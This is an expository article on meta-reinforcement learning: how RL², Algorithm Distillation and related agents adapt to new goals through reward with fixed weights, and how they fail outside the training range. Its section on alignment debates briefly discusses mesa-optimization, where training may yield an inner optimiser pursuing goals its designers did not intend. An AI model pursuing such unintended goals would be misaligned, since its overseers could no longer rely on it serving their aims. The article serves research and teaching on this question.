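# Giving in-context reinforcement learners new goals through reward, in familiar and unfamiliar environments

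## What it means to give a trained agent a new goal through reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect reward. The reward is a number that the designers assign to events, such as a point for reaching a door or a penalty for falling over. Learning ordinarily stops when training ends, because the designers freeze the agent's weights, the numerical parameters of its neural network. Giving the agent a new goal then requires another round of training.

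Some agents, after training on many tasks, can use the rewards they receive in a new task to get better at it, even though their weights stay fixed. If the rewards change, the agent's behaviour changes too, sometimes within a few attempts. Retargeting through reward means changing what a trained agent pursues by changing only the rewards it receives at test time. It often works in the kind of environment the agent trained in, but often fails when the rules, the agent's body or its observations are of an unfamiliar kind. Researchers disagree about what an agent that behaves this way has learned.

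### States, actions, dynamics and reward

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard formalism, the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, such as the position and speed of a robot, and the agent takes an action $a$. The dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$, and the reward function $R(s, a)$ gives the reward. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. An episode runs for a set number of steps, and then the environment resets. The agent's score for the episode is the return $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

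This definition does not require the agent to see the reward. An ordinary policy takes only the state as input. The reward affects the policy only through the training algorithm, which adjusts the weights so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. Once the weights are frozen, a new reward function has no effect on the agent's behavior. A robot trained to walk forward will keep walking forward even if it is now rewarded for walking backward.

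### Two loops of learning

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) changes this by nesting one learning process inside another. A task is one environment together with one reward function, and training draws tasks $M$ from a distribution $p(M)$. The inner loop runs within a single task: the agent acts, observes what follows and adapts, usually over several episodes that together make up a trial. The outer loop runs across tasks, and slowly changes the weights $\theta$ so that the inner loop does better. In the notation of Beck and colleagues, slightly simplified, the outer loop maximises

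$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)} \left[ \sum_{k=K}^{H} G_k \right],$$

where $G_k$ is the return of episode $k$ and $H$ is the length of the trial. The first $K$ episodes are free exploration. If $K = 0$, every episode counts, and the agent has to weigh finding out more about the task against cashing in on what it has already found.

The inner loop can take different forms. In MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning), it is a conventional RL algorithm that adjusts the policy's weights by gradient steps from a starting point that the outer loop has chosen. In RL², the inner loop leaves the weights fixed, and the agent adapts through its memory. The RL² network is recurrent, so it carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step, it updates the hidden state using the current state, its previous action and its previous reward. The agent keeps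 its hidden state from one episode to the next and resets it only when a new task begins.

This section is about RL² agents and later versions that replace the recurrent network with a transformer that reads the record of past steps. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes them as policies of the form $\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t, C_t)$, where the context $C_t$ may be everything that has happened in the task so far. In-context reinforcement learning is the improvement of such a policy as $C_t$ grows while the parameters $\theta$ stay fixed.

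For these agents, reward is an observation, which is why an agent with frozen weights can respond to a new goal. But reward at test time doesn't change the weights, and the outer loop has already determined how the network uses what it observes, which limits how the agent can respond. Beck and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off with a robot cook. A memory-based robot may need to touch a hot stove only once, if at all, while a gradient-based one may touch it several times before it has enough data for an update. But the memory-based robot is unlikely to learn to use a stove if it never encountered one in training. The gradient-based robot could still learn with enough data, because its inner loop is a real learning algorithm whatever the task, though one with rather weak guarantees.

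### A task as two hidden parameters

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) splits a task into a pair of unknowns $(c_d, c_r)$, where $c_d$ sets the dynamics and $c_r$ sets the reward function. The agent sees neither and has to infer both from its trajectory of states, actions and rewards.

In Wind, one of their test environments, an agent travels from a starting point towards a goal while a wind pushes it off course. The direction of the wind is $c_d$ and the position of the goal is $c_r$. The agent can learn about the wind just by moving and seeing where it ends up, but it can learn about the goal only from rewards.

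Task inference means working out which of the tasks known from training the agent now faces. The agent must also be able to act on the answer. Goal-conditioned competence is the ability to reach goals of the kinds met in training when a goal signal selects one of them. In goal-conditioned RL, the designers supply that signal directly, for example as the coordinates of a target. By contrast, an in-context learner has to infer its task, as Moeini and colleagues point out.

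### Five ways a test can differ from training

"The agent generalised to new tasks" is ambiguous without knowing which of the two parameters changed and by how much. The table lists five different changes, with an example of each in a simple grid world where the agent moves from cell to cell.

| Change at test time | What differs | Example in a grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out reward inside the range | $c_r$ takes a value that training skipped but surrounded | The goal lies between positions used in training |
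| Held-out reward outside the range | $c_r$ lies beyond anything that training sampled | The goal lies in a corner that training never used |
| Parametric variation | A number in $c_d$ changes; the structure stays | A wind blows harder |
| New rule | The structure of the dynamics changes | Certain tiles swap left and right |
| New observation or action spaces | The agent receives or can do different things | A camera image replaces coordinates |

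Whether a reward lies inside or outside the range depends on what training sampled. In their Wind test, Grigsby and colleagues trained on every wind direction but left out all goals in the upper-left quadrant. A new goal in one of the other three quadrants is a held-out reward inside the range, while a goal in the missing quadrant is outside it. The same distinction applies to numerical parameters of the dynamics. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the standard terms, interpolation for values within the limits of training and extrapolation for values beyond them, and notes that a test can interpolate along one dimension while extrapolating along another.

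Goals can also fall outside the training range to different degrees. Beck and colleagues imagine an agent that has learned to look for goals along a semicircle. If the goals move to a larger semicircle, the old sweep is no longer the best strategy, but it may still beat starting from scratch. If they move to a semicircle in the opposite direction, the old sweep could do harm. Some rewards have no obvious scale, so deciding whether they are outside the range means judging the behaviour rather than measuring it. For example, Grigsby and colleagues trained one simulated walker only on a reward for walking, then tested it on walking backward and crouching, which most people would put outside the range.

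Parametric variation here means a change to a number in the dynamics and nothing else, but the literature uses the term more loosely. The robot-arm benchmark *Meta-World* (2019) defines a task by a reward function, an initial object position and a target position. It calls the difference between reaching for a puck in different places parametric, and the difference between reaching for a puck and opening a window non-parametric. But a target position is part of the goal, so it belongs to $c_r$. The benchmark's distinction still matters for difficulty, since its successor, *Meta-World+* (2025), reports that current methods struggle less with variations of a single skill than with sets of skills.

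A parametric variation can also be a weaker test than it looks. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) give the example of a grid with a hidden wind. An agent crossing the open floor drifts downwind, so its position is already evidence of the wind. If the agent moves along the downwind wall, the wall stops it from drifting. In both cases, memory can add little. They measure how much information the hidden parameter $\theta$ (here a wind, not a set of weights) carries about the next state once the current state and action are known, $I(\theta; s' \mid s, a)$. For a randomly moving agent in their strongest winds, this was 0.077. It was 0.871 when they compared the winds evenly across all interior positions and ignored the evidence in the agent's position. An agent might therefore cope with such a variation while inferring almost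 nothing from its history.

When the observation or action space is new, the first obstacle is that the network may not fit it. For example, a network built to take in four numbers cannot take in forty. Designers get around this in several ways. In one that Moeini and colleagues describe, each available action is labeled with a random vector, the network outputs a vector, and the agent takes the action whose label is closest to that output. This makes it possible to test the agent on new actions, but does not guarantee that it will act sensibly.

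### A goal hidden in one of sixteen cells

A small example shows how an agent can learn from reward very efficiently and still fail when the goal is of a kind it didn't train on. The example adapts a grid that *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) used to illustrate exploration, but removes some cells from training.

For example, an agent might have to find a goal in one cell of a four-by-four grid, starting from the lower-right corner. Entering the goal cell gives a reward of 1, and entering any other cell gives 0. Moves always succeed, so $c_d$ never changes and only $c_r$, the position of the goal, is unknown. In training, the goal was never in the four cells of the upper-left block and was equally likely to be in any of the other 12.

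An agent that has absorbed this distribution perfectly starts with a belief of $1/12$ in each of the 12 cells and zero in the rest. Each empty cell it visits drops out, and the others share the probability equally, so after $n$ empty cells each remaining candidate has

$$b_n = \frac{1}{12 - n}.$$

After five empty cells, each remaining candidate has a $1/7$ chance of being the goal. The best strategy is to search the remaining candidates without retracing any steps, which is possible in this grid because one path visits all 12 exactly once. On average the agent finds the goal on visit $(12 + 1)/2 = 6.5$. From the next episode on, it walks straight there. Zintgraf and colleagues call such a strategy Bayes-optimal because it explores only when doing so raises the expected return. They contrast it with a cruder method, posterior sampling, in which the agent guesses one possible goal, takes the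 shortest route to it and then guesses again, often crossing cells it has already ruled out.

When the goal is in the upper-left block, the agent makes its sweep and finds 12 empty cells. Every hypothesis it had now has probability zero, so Bayes' rule gives no answer, because rescaling the probabilities to sum to one would mean dividing zero by zero. A neural network will still produce an action, but the outer loop never shaped what it does after finding 12 different empty cells, because in training a goal always turned up by the twelfth at the latest. The agent might wander into the block, repeat its old circuit, or stand still. If anything, training discouraged entering the block, since doing so took time and never earned reward.

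This calculation is a limiting case because it treats cells as unrelated labels, and real networks are less brittle than it implies. A network that receives coordinates may well treat a cell it never saw rewarded much like its neighbours, as if it had given each of the 16 cells at least a small probability of holding the goal. If that small probability were the same for every cell, each of the last four would have a probability of $1/4$ after the 12 empty visits, and the agent would find the goal within four more. Only a test can show whether a given agent behaves this way.

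Finding the goal and pursuing it are also separate problems. Suppose the agent happens to enter the upper-left block and receives the reward of 1. If it returns in the next episode, it explored badly but could pursue the new goal once it had evidence. If it keeps sweeping the 12 familiar cells, it could not pursue the goal even with that evidence. A good experiment has to distinguish these two problems, because either can produce a final score of zero.

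Compare a planner, a program that receives the reward function $R$ as an input along with the dynamics $P$. It can apply value iteration, a textbook method that repeats the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right]$$

until the values stop changing. Say that the episode ends at the goal and $\gamma = 0.9$. Then a cell next to the goal gets the value 1, a cell two steps away gets 0.9, a cell three steps away gets 0.81, and the planner walks uphill. The procedure is identical for all 16 cells. The upper-left block is nothing special to it, because no set of past goals went into it. What it does depend on is $P$. Give it the wrong dynamics and it may fail for every goal.

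The comparison is a little unfair because the planner is given $R$, which the agent has to discover. A fairer comparison would be with a system that first estimates $R$ from the rewards it receives and then plans with the estimate. This system could also fail on the upper-left block if its estimator could only output one of the 12 familiar goals. Its planner could handle any goal but would never receive the right one. So a failure on an unfamiliar goal does not by itself show whether the problem is in estimating the goal or in planning for it.

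### Retargetable search, inner search and inner control

The planner is a simple example of general-purpose search, which some AI alignment researchers expect to find inside trained networks. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) defines this as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Its key feature is that it is retargetable, meaning that the same process can work towards a different goal when given one. His example is A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that accepts any start and end point on a map.

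Under this definition, the process need not solve every possible problem or consider complete plans one at a time. It may rely heavily on heuristics, rules of thumb that direct the search to promising places. Wentworth argues that good heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not much on the goal. For example, straight-line distance is a decent guide to road routes between most pairs of cities, but it is useless for moderating an online debate.

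Wentworth's slightly earlier post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), better known by its subtitle, "Just Retarget the Search", proposes a practical use for the idea. If a network contains a retargetable search process, and its internal concepts match human ones well enough for people to find the concept they want, then engineers with good enough tools could locate the search and point it directly at that concept. This would mean editing the network's internals, whereas retargeting through reward works only through the agent's ordinary inputs, so success at one would not guarantee success at the other.

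Replies to that post dispute how separable the goal would be. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued that search is slow compared with heuristics, so performance would depend mostly on which plans are considered at all, and that the heuristics might be specific to the goal as well as the setting. Wentworth answered that there are general ways to generate heuristics. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives straight-line distance as a heuristic for any two points in it. Another commenter argued that the chess program Stockfish could search for a new objective, such as having as many pawns as possible, but that the specialised heuristics that make it strong are about winning, and its table of solved endgames would be useless. Retargetability in this sense is the degree to which an agent stays competent when its goal changes.

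In the cases that follow, retargetable search means a process that takes a goal as a separable input and finds actions that achieve it, for a wide range of goals.

A trained agent might also reach its goals without search. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, distinguishes between processes that look through a set of possibilities and pick one, and processes that steer towards a target moment by moment and cannot try out alternatives, such as a thermostat or a guided missile. This distinction gives two terms for what happens inside a network. Inner search means that the network generates candidate actions or plans and selects among them by how well they serve an objective. Inner control means that it maps each situation to a move that tends to bring the goal closer, without comparing alternatives.

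The agent in the grid searches the world by going from cell to cell until it finds the goal. From outside, a fixed habit of sweeping the grid would look the same. The planner searches a model before it moves. Wentworth makes this distinction in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, and only searching the model counts as inner search.

The ability to switch goals on request does not show that an agent searches over plans. A thermostat can be set to a new temperature within a narrow range, yet it compares no plans. Stockfish does compare many plans, but it would lose much of its strength if someone changed its goal.

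### Two readings of the same pattern

On one reading, training across many tasks produces something close to a retargetable search, in which the agent's memory turns rewards into an estimate of the goal and a general process finds actions that serve it. That process relies on knowledge of the environment, so it fails in unfamiliar environments, as the planner does with the wrong dynamics. If Wentworth's claim about heuristics is right, we should expect the agent to adapt to new goals but not to unfamiliar environments.

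On the other reading, the agent has already learned to pursue the training goals in the training environments, and it uses rewards to select which of these abilities to apply, without needing to search. Moeini and colleagues report a hypothesis of this kind about the early memory-based agents, in which the network identifies training tasks that resemble the current one and acts as if it were in one of them. The agent would then succeed at new goals when they are close to old ones, but fail in a new world because nothing in training resembles it.

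Both readings predict that the agent will succeed on a held-out reward within the training range, and both can accommodate failure under new rules or with a new body. Their predictions differ when the reward is well outside that range but the agent knows the environment thoroughly. If the agent has learned a general search, it should still cope once it has the evidence, but not if it has learned a stock of skills. Without some amendment, neither reading predicts that an agent will carry its learning into an environment unrelated to any in training.

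## Recurrent agents on bandits and mazes

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) introduced the earliest agents of this kind. The two groups worked in parallel and described nearly the same design in the same month.

In both, the network receives its past actions and rewards as inputs, and its memory lasts until the task changes. Duan and colleagues also give it a flag that marks the end of an episode. The outer loop counts the reward from every episode of a task, so exploring in the first episode is worthwhile if it improves the second enough to make up for any lost reward. The network can therefore learn to explore without anyone writing an exploration rule. Wang and colleagues reset the memory at every "episode", but they use the word for the whole encounter with one task.

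### Bandits

Both groups began with bandits, a standard problem named after slot machines, in which the agent repeatedly chooses which of several arms to pull. In the basic version, the agent has a fixed number of pulls, and each pull of arm $i$ gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. The agent's actions never change the state, so there are no dynamics to learn and tasks differ only in their rewards. Agents are usually compared with the Gittins index, a rule that is Bayes-optimal when the number of pulls is unlimited and later rewards are discounted.

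Duan and colleagues drew each arm's reward probability $p_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 in both training and testing, and averaged total reward over 1,000 test bandits. With ten arms and 100 pulls, RL² collected 83.5, the Gittins rule 82.8 and random pulling 49.9. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² collected 438.9, less than the Gittins rule's 463.7. The same architecture matched the Gittins rule when they trained it to imitate the rule's choices, so the network was capable of doing better and the outer loop had failed to find suitable weights.

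The RL² experiments also included small random worlds of ten states and five actions, each with new transitions and rewards. Over ten episodes, RL² beat every hand-designed method in the comparison (156.2 against 150.2 for the best of them). Over 100 episodes, it scored slightly below the best (1,913.7 against 1,973.9). So the network could handle unfamiliar dynamics as well as unfamiliar rewards, provided they came from the same generator as its training worlds.

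Wang and colleagues varied the distribution of two-armed bandits. The arms' reward probabilities were independent in one version and linked in four others, where $p_1 = 1 - p_2$ and a pull of either arm is evidence about both. The linked probabilities were 0.1 and 0.9 in the easy version, 0.25 and 0.75 in the medium one, 0.4 and 0.6 in the hard one, and anything from 0 to 1 in the uniform one. They trained agents on each version and tested them on the others. Agents trained on linked arms did well on linked arms but worse on independent ones, where it is a mistake to infer one arm's probability from the other's. Agents trained on easy or medium bandits did about as well on hard ones as agents trained on hard ones, but training on hard bandits carried over poorly to other versions.

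Interpolation explains part of this, since 0.4 and 0.6 lie between 0.1 and 0.9. But agents trained on the medium version also handled the easy one, which lies outside their training range.

An agent's response to reward can be a convention it learned in training, as an eleven-armed bandit task shows. One arm pays 5 and nine pay 1. The eleventh, always the same arm, pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount is a code for the arm that pays 5, so 0.2 means arm 2. The agent has five pulls. The trained agent pulls the eleventh arm first, then pulls the arm it indicates four times, for an average of $0.55 + 4 \times 5 = 20.55$. Trying the other ten arms one by one, and staying with the one that pays 5 if it turned up, would average only 11. No general-purpose learner could work out the code in five pulls, because nothing in the rewards links 0.2 to arm 2. The outer loop built that link into the agent's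 weights during training. If the code changed at test time, we should expect the agent to pull the wrong arm.

Wang and colleagues also ran a control on the two-armed bandits in which they removed only the reward from the network's inputs. Performance dropped to chance, which shows that the agents' choices depended on the reward they received at test time.

### Mazes and pictures

Duan and colleagues then trained RL² to navigate mazes from camera images. The reward was 1 for reaching the target, with penalties of 0.04 for each time step and 0.001 for bumping into a wall. Training used 1,000 combinations of layout and target position, with two episodes in each, and testing used 1,000 new combinations. In new mazes of the training size, five cells by five, successful runs averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In nine-by-nine mazes, larger than any in training, the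 averages were 180.1 and 151.8, and the agent still reached the target in about 97% of episodes. The second run was no longer than the first in 91.7% of the small mazes but only 71.4% of the large ones.

Given five episodes in a small maze instead of two, the agent didn't keep improving after the second. The third, fourth and fifth episodes were slightly longer, at 42.6, 43.5 and 43.9 steps, and the agent sometimes forgot where the target was and explored again. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly between training runs. The agent had learned roughly what it was trained to do, which was to explore once and then go back once. Because the layout and target changed together, the experiment cannot separate adaptation to new dynamics from adaptation to a new goal. The reward also never marked anything except arrival at the target.

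Wang and colleagues have a better example of retargeting, adapted from Harry Harlow's 1949 experiments with monkeys. The agent sees two pictures side by side. Choosing one gives a reward of 1 and choosing the other gives -1. The pair stays the same for up to ten rounds, while the pictures swap sides at random. The first choice has to be a guess. From the second round on, a well-trained agent always picked the rewarded picture, whichever one it had tried first. The test pictures came from a set of 1,000 not used in training, so a single reward or penalty was enough to attach the goal to a new picture. The rest of the task was the same as in training, though, with one good picture and one bad. Even with the better of two network designs and the best settings, only 43% of training runs reached this level.

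They also reinterpreted an earlier navigation experiment in which the maze stayed fixed and the goal moved among four alcoves. The agent needed about 100 steps to find the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits, while a network without memory did not improve. Only the reward varied, but the agent had trained on the same alcoves.

### The two-step task

Wang and colleagues tested whether these agents planned, with a task that neuroscientists use to distinguish model-free from model-based decision-making. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and repeats actions that have been rewarded. A model-based learner knows where each action tends to lead and uses that knowledge to work out which action is best now.

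Every round starts in state $S_1$. Action $a_1$ leads to $S_2$ with probability 0.75 and to $S_3$ with probability 0.25, and action $a_2$ reverses these probabilities. One second-stage state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other does so with probability 0.1. The better state is chosen at random at the start of each task and stays fixed for ten rounds. The transition probabilities are the same in every task.

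Suppose the agent takes $a_2$, reaches $S_2$ through the less likely transition, and receives a reward. A simple model-free learner credits $a_2$ and repeats it. A model-based learner infers that $S_2$ is probably the good state and switches to $a_1$, which reaches it more reliably. If this was the first round, the reward raises the probability that $S_2$ is the good state from 0.5 to 0.9. $S_2$ will then give a reward with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, and $S_3$ with probability 0.18. Action $a_1$ therefore leads to a reward with probability $0.75 \times 0.82 + 0.25 \times 0.18 = 0.66$, and $a_2$ with probability 0.34.

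After a common transition, both learners do the same thing, so only the rare transitions are informative:

| Last round | Model-free choice | Model-based choice |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

The network's choices followed the model-based column, although a model-free algorithm had trained it. Neuroscientists would usually count this as planning, but Wang and colleagues pointed out that a model-free system can produce the same pattern if it represents its situation in the right way. They suspected that their network did this.

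For example, the rule "after a reward in $S_2$ or a blank in $S_3$, choose $a_1$; otherwise choose $a_2$" reproduces all four rows of the model-based column without looking ahead or registering whether a transition was rare. The transition probabilities never changed, so the outer loop could train this rule into the weights. There were also only two possible reward settings, both common in training. The experiment shows that the network learned something different from the algorithm that trained it, but it can't show whether the network would plan for a new goal. Reversing the transition probabilities at test time would have been more informative, since an agent with the fixed rule would keep choosing the wrong action, while a planner that noticed the change could correct itself. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) still lists the result as a success of the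 theory, but keeps "model-based" in quotation marks.

### A learning algorithm out of thin air?

In 2020, this family of results started an argument among AI alignment researchers. Adam Scholl's post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* (2020) drew on an interview with Botvinick, a co-author of Wang's who directed neuroscience research at DeepMind, and on the group's 2018 paper about the prefrontal cortex. Scholl reports that the researchers had not intended to build a second learning algorithm, but that one emerged, and that they came to think this would happen whenever a system has memory, an RL algorithm trains its weights, and its inputs form a series of related tasks.

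Scholl's main evidence was that the network kept improving after its weights were fixed, so it had to be learning in its activations. This inner learning procedure also behaved differently from the outer one that trained the weights. On bandits whose payoffs changed over time, the network adjusted its choices faster when the changes were frequent. Scholl considered this a fairly clear case of mesa-optimization, in which training produces a system that itself runs an optimisation process. Such a process may pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

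Rohin Shah replied that all of this follows from basic RL theory. The best policy for a bandit has to keep track of past rewards, because nothing else reveals which arm is good, and RL algorithms tend to find policies close to the best one. Anyone who accepts both points should have predicted the result, so seeing it should not change their mind. A bandit agent uses its past rewards to choose an arm, just as a Pong agent uses the ball's position to choose a move. Shah did not object to calling this a learned learning algorithm, but did object to treating it as evidence that the network contains a search process, since a memorised set of responses could also produce good behaviour in the training environment.

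Scholl answered that the two-step experiment seemed to point to look-ahead planning, and found it hard to imagine how the maze agent could locate its target so reliably without searching. Both arguments are weak, because Wang and colleagues themselves doubted the planning interpretation, and an agent can search a maze by walking through it. I think Shah was right about what the behaviour could prove. Scholl later added a note to the post saying that Shah and another alignment researcher, Evan Hubinger, disagreed with its interpretation.

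That leaves open what procedure the network does learn. One commenter suggested that it might just pick whichever option had recently given the most reward. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) gives a reason to think it does more than that. Ordinary networks learn the structure of a problem in stages, whereas meta-trained recurrent networks learned almost all of it at once, as Bayes-optimal inference would. *Meta-learned models of cognition*, which Botvinick and Wang co-wrote, builds a research programme in psychology on that correspondence. But such a procedure is optimal for the kinds of tasks the network was trained on, and in a grid like the one with the missing upper-left block, the assumptions learned from those tasks leave the agent stuck. Testing agents outside the training range would show how much those assumptions matter.

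### New rewards and new dynamics, tested separately

Mendonca, Geng and colleagues, in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (2020), ran such tests on rewards and dynamics separately. Their method, MIER, splits the job in two. A model predicts the next state and reward from the current state, the action and a short vector $\phi$ that describes the task. In a new task, MIER adjusts $\phi$ until the predictions fit the data:

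$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \alpha \nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \hat{p}(s', r \mid s, a; \theta, \phi)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the step and $\theta$ the weights of the model. A policy then acts on the state and $\phi$.

When a new task is far from the training tasks, $\phi$ may describe it well, but the policy may still be unable to use $\phi$ because it was never trained on such values. MIER therefore continues training the policy. It takes states from old tasks, chooses actions with the current policy, and uses the adapted model to predict the next states and rewards in the new task. If only the reward has changed, it keeps the old transitions and replaces their rewards. This second stage changes the policy's weights, so MIER as a whole is not in-context learning.

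The tests used two simulated bodies, a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah and a four-legged ant:

| What changed | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah's target speed, easier version | 0 to 2.5 m/s | 2.5 to 3 m/s |
| Half-cheetah's target speed, harder version | 0 to 1.5 m/s | 2.5 to 3 m/s |
| Ant's target direction | Three quarters of the circle | The remaining quarter |
| Half-cheetah's reversed joints | Three of the first five | The sixth and two others |
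| Ant's reversed joints | Four of the first seven | The eighth and three others |

Reversing a joint means a command to bend it one way bends it the other way. The agents had experienced reversals of other joints, but not of that one.

MIER matched or beat the earlier methods on both kinds of shift. Where Mendonca and colleagues measured performance by distance from the training speeds and directions, every method got worse as the distance grew. Retraining the policy helped with both new speeds and reversed joints. On the ant with reversed joints, adjusting $\phi$ alone did about as well as PEARL, which infers a description of the task and leaves its policy fixed. Retraining the policy improved the result further. This suggests that a good estimate of the task is often not enough, because the policy may be unable to act on it. Mendonca and colleagues compared MIER with RL² only within the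 training range, so these results are only indirect evidence about RL².

### Do the agents keep improving?

Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues tested RL² in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021). A learning method is consistent if it finds the best solution to any task, given unlimited data and some further assumptions. Methods that keep updating their weights, such as MAML, are conventionally considered consistent, but RL² is not, because its fixed network may be unable to represent an unfamiliar task or to act on the resulting hidden state.

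Xiong and colleagues wanted to know whether this matters in practice, and measured it with a score:

$$c = \frac{R_{\text{adapted}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{scratch}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}.$$

Each $R$ is a return on the new task. $R_{\text{adapted}}$ is the return of the meta-trained agent after it has adapted, $R_{\text{untrained}}$ is the return of a network with its initial random weights, and $R_{\text{scratch}}$ is the return of that same network after training on the new task alone. A score of 1 means the agent does as well as one trained from scratch, and a score of 0 means it does no better than an untrained one.

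In the navigation tests, a point starts at the centre of a circle and must reach a goal on the edge. The goals in training all lay in one quarter of the circle and the test goals in another. In one version, the reward at each step is the negative of the distance to the goal. In the other, the reward is zero except near the goal. The half-cheetah trained on one band of speeds, 1 m/s wide, and then had to run at speeds in another band, or simply as far as possible forward or backward. In the last test, the half-cheetah and the ant exchanged tasks, which changed the body as well. The table gives the average scores, including those for RL² when its weights could keep changing:

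| Test outside the training range | RL², weights fixed | RL², weights updated | MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, reward at every distance | −0.49 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Navigation, reward only near the goal | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Half-cheetah, new speeds | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Half-cheetah, from speed to direction | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Half-cheetah and ant exchanged | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

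The first row is the strongest evidence against the idea that RL² had learned a search that works for any goal. The physics was the same as in training, and every step gave the agent evidence about where the goal was, so it did not have to find the goal by chance first. Yet with its weights fixed, it did worse than a random network. The result doesn't show whether the agent failed to infer the goal or inferred it but could not pursue it. Training was also very narrow, so the agent may never have had reason to learn to move in the other directions. Small changes in the half-cheetah's target speed hurt performance less than large ones.

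When the reward appeared only near the goal, exploration was the problem. Xiong and colleagues trained VariBAD, a relative of RL² that learns task inference separately from its policy, on goals to the left and tested it on goals to the right. It followed a fixed path to the left. Updating its weights happened to disrupt this path, and it sometimes wandered toward the new goals. MAML also searched only where the training goals had been, so it never received a reward it could learn from and its gradients stayed at zero. Consistency in theory therefore didn't guarantee success. The updates that helped RL² recover amounted to ordinary training, with budgets of 2 to 10 million steps.

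### What later work has found

Such tests remained uncommon. *Meta-DT* (2024) notes that most meta-RL studies keep their test goals within the range of the training goals. It repeated the ant experiment, training on three quarters of the circle and testing on the last. Its method, which includes a learned world model, beat the alternatives. In *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a rival method did adequately inside the training range but much worse outside it, while a method with a world model held up better. Both results come from the designers of the winning method. Still, along with MIER, they suggest that a system with an explicit world model handles goals beyond the training range better than one that maps its history straight to actions.

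Researchers have also trained language models across tasks. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), agents trained this way on four types of simulated household chore succeeded on 81.0% of attempts at one unseen type and 50.2% at another, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for agents trained with ordinary RL.

On Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, *Graceful task adaptation with a bi-hemispheric RL agent* (2024) found that RL² agents did better than chance on every unseen task except picking an object out of a bin. But the agents were also poor at picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, one of their training tasks. They may have struggled with the bin task more because they hadn't learned to pick up objects and place them well than because the task was new.

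## Algorithm Distillation and the hidden goal in a dark room

RL² agents respond to reward because the outer loop trains them to collect as much of it as they can. Algorithm Distillation (AD) gets similar behaviour from imitation alone, by training a network to predict the actions of another RL algorithm while that algorithm is still learning. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang et al., 2022) found that the network then improved at new tasks on its own, with its weights fixed. The result startled some AI alignment researchers, who took it as strong evidence of a learning algorithm inside a trained network. One of them, Sam Marks, looked more closely at the tasks and argued that a simple habit would be enough to produce the improvement.

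### Copying a learner

The designers first run an ordinary RL algorithm, called the source, on many tasks. It starts from scratch each time and continues until it has solved the task. They save every observation, action and reward in order, which gives a learning history where the behaviour is clumsy at first and skilled by the end.

They then train a transformer to predict each action from what came before it. If the source took action $a$ after history $h$ and current observation $o$, the loss for that step is

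$$\ell(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, o),$$

and training minimises the total over every step of every history. The loss is low when the network gives a high probability to the action that the source actually took. Rewards appear only among the inputs, and nothing in the loss favours a high return.

The network starts a new task with an empty context. Each action it takes is added to the context along with the result, and the oldest step is dropped once the context is full. If the context looks like the record of a half-trained learner, the best prediction of the next action is what a slightly better learner would do, so each episode can go a little better than the last.

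This only works if the context spans several episodes. The source's policy hardly changes within one short episode, so a network with only that much context can predict well by copying the current policy. It also has no record of where the source found the reward in earlier episodes. When Laskin and colleagues varied the context length on a grid world, improvement first appeared with a context of about one episode, and near-optimal learning required a context of two to four.

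A long context is not enough for a network to improve with experience. A control called expert distillation used the same network and context length but trained only on expert behaviour. In most environments, this network did not improve with experience. The experts already knew where to go, so the training data contained no examples of searching.

### What a perfect copy would do

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive the policy that minimises this loss. For a context $x$ of a kind that occurs in training, the ideal network chooses action $a$ with probability

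$$\pi^*(a \mid x) = \sum_M P(M \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, M).$$

The first factor is the probability of each training task $M$ given the context, and the second is the probability that the source would take action $a$ in that task. Ma and colleagues describe this as inferring the task and then acting as the source would.

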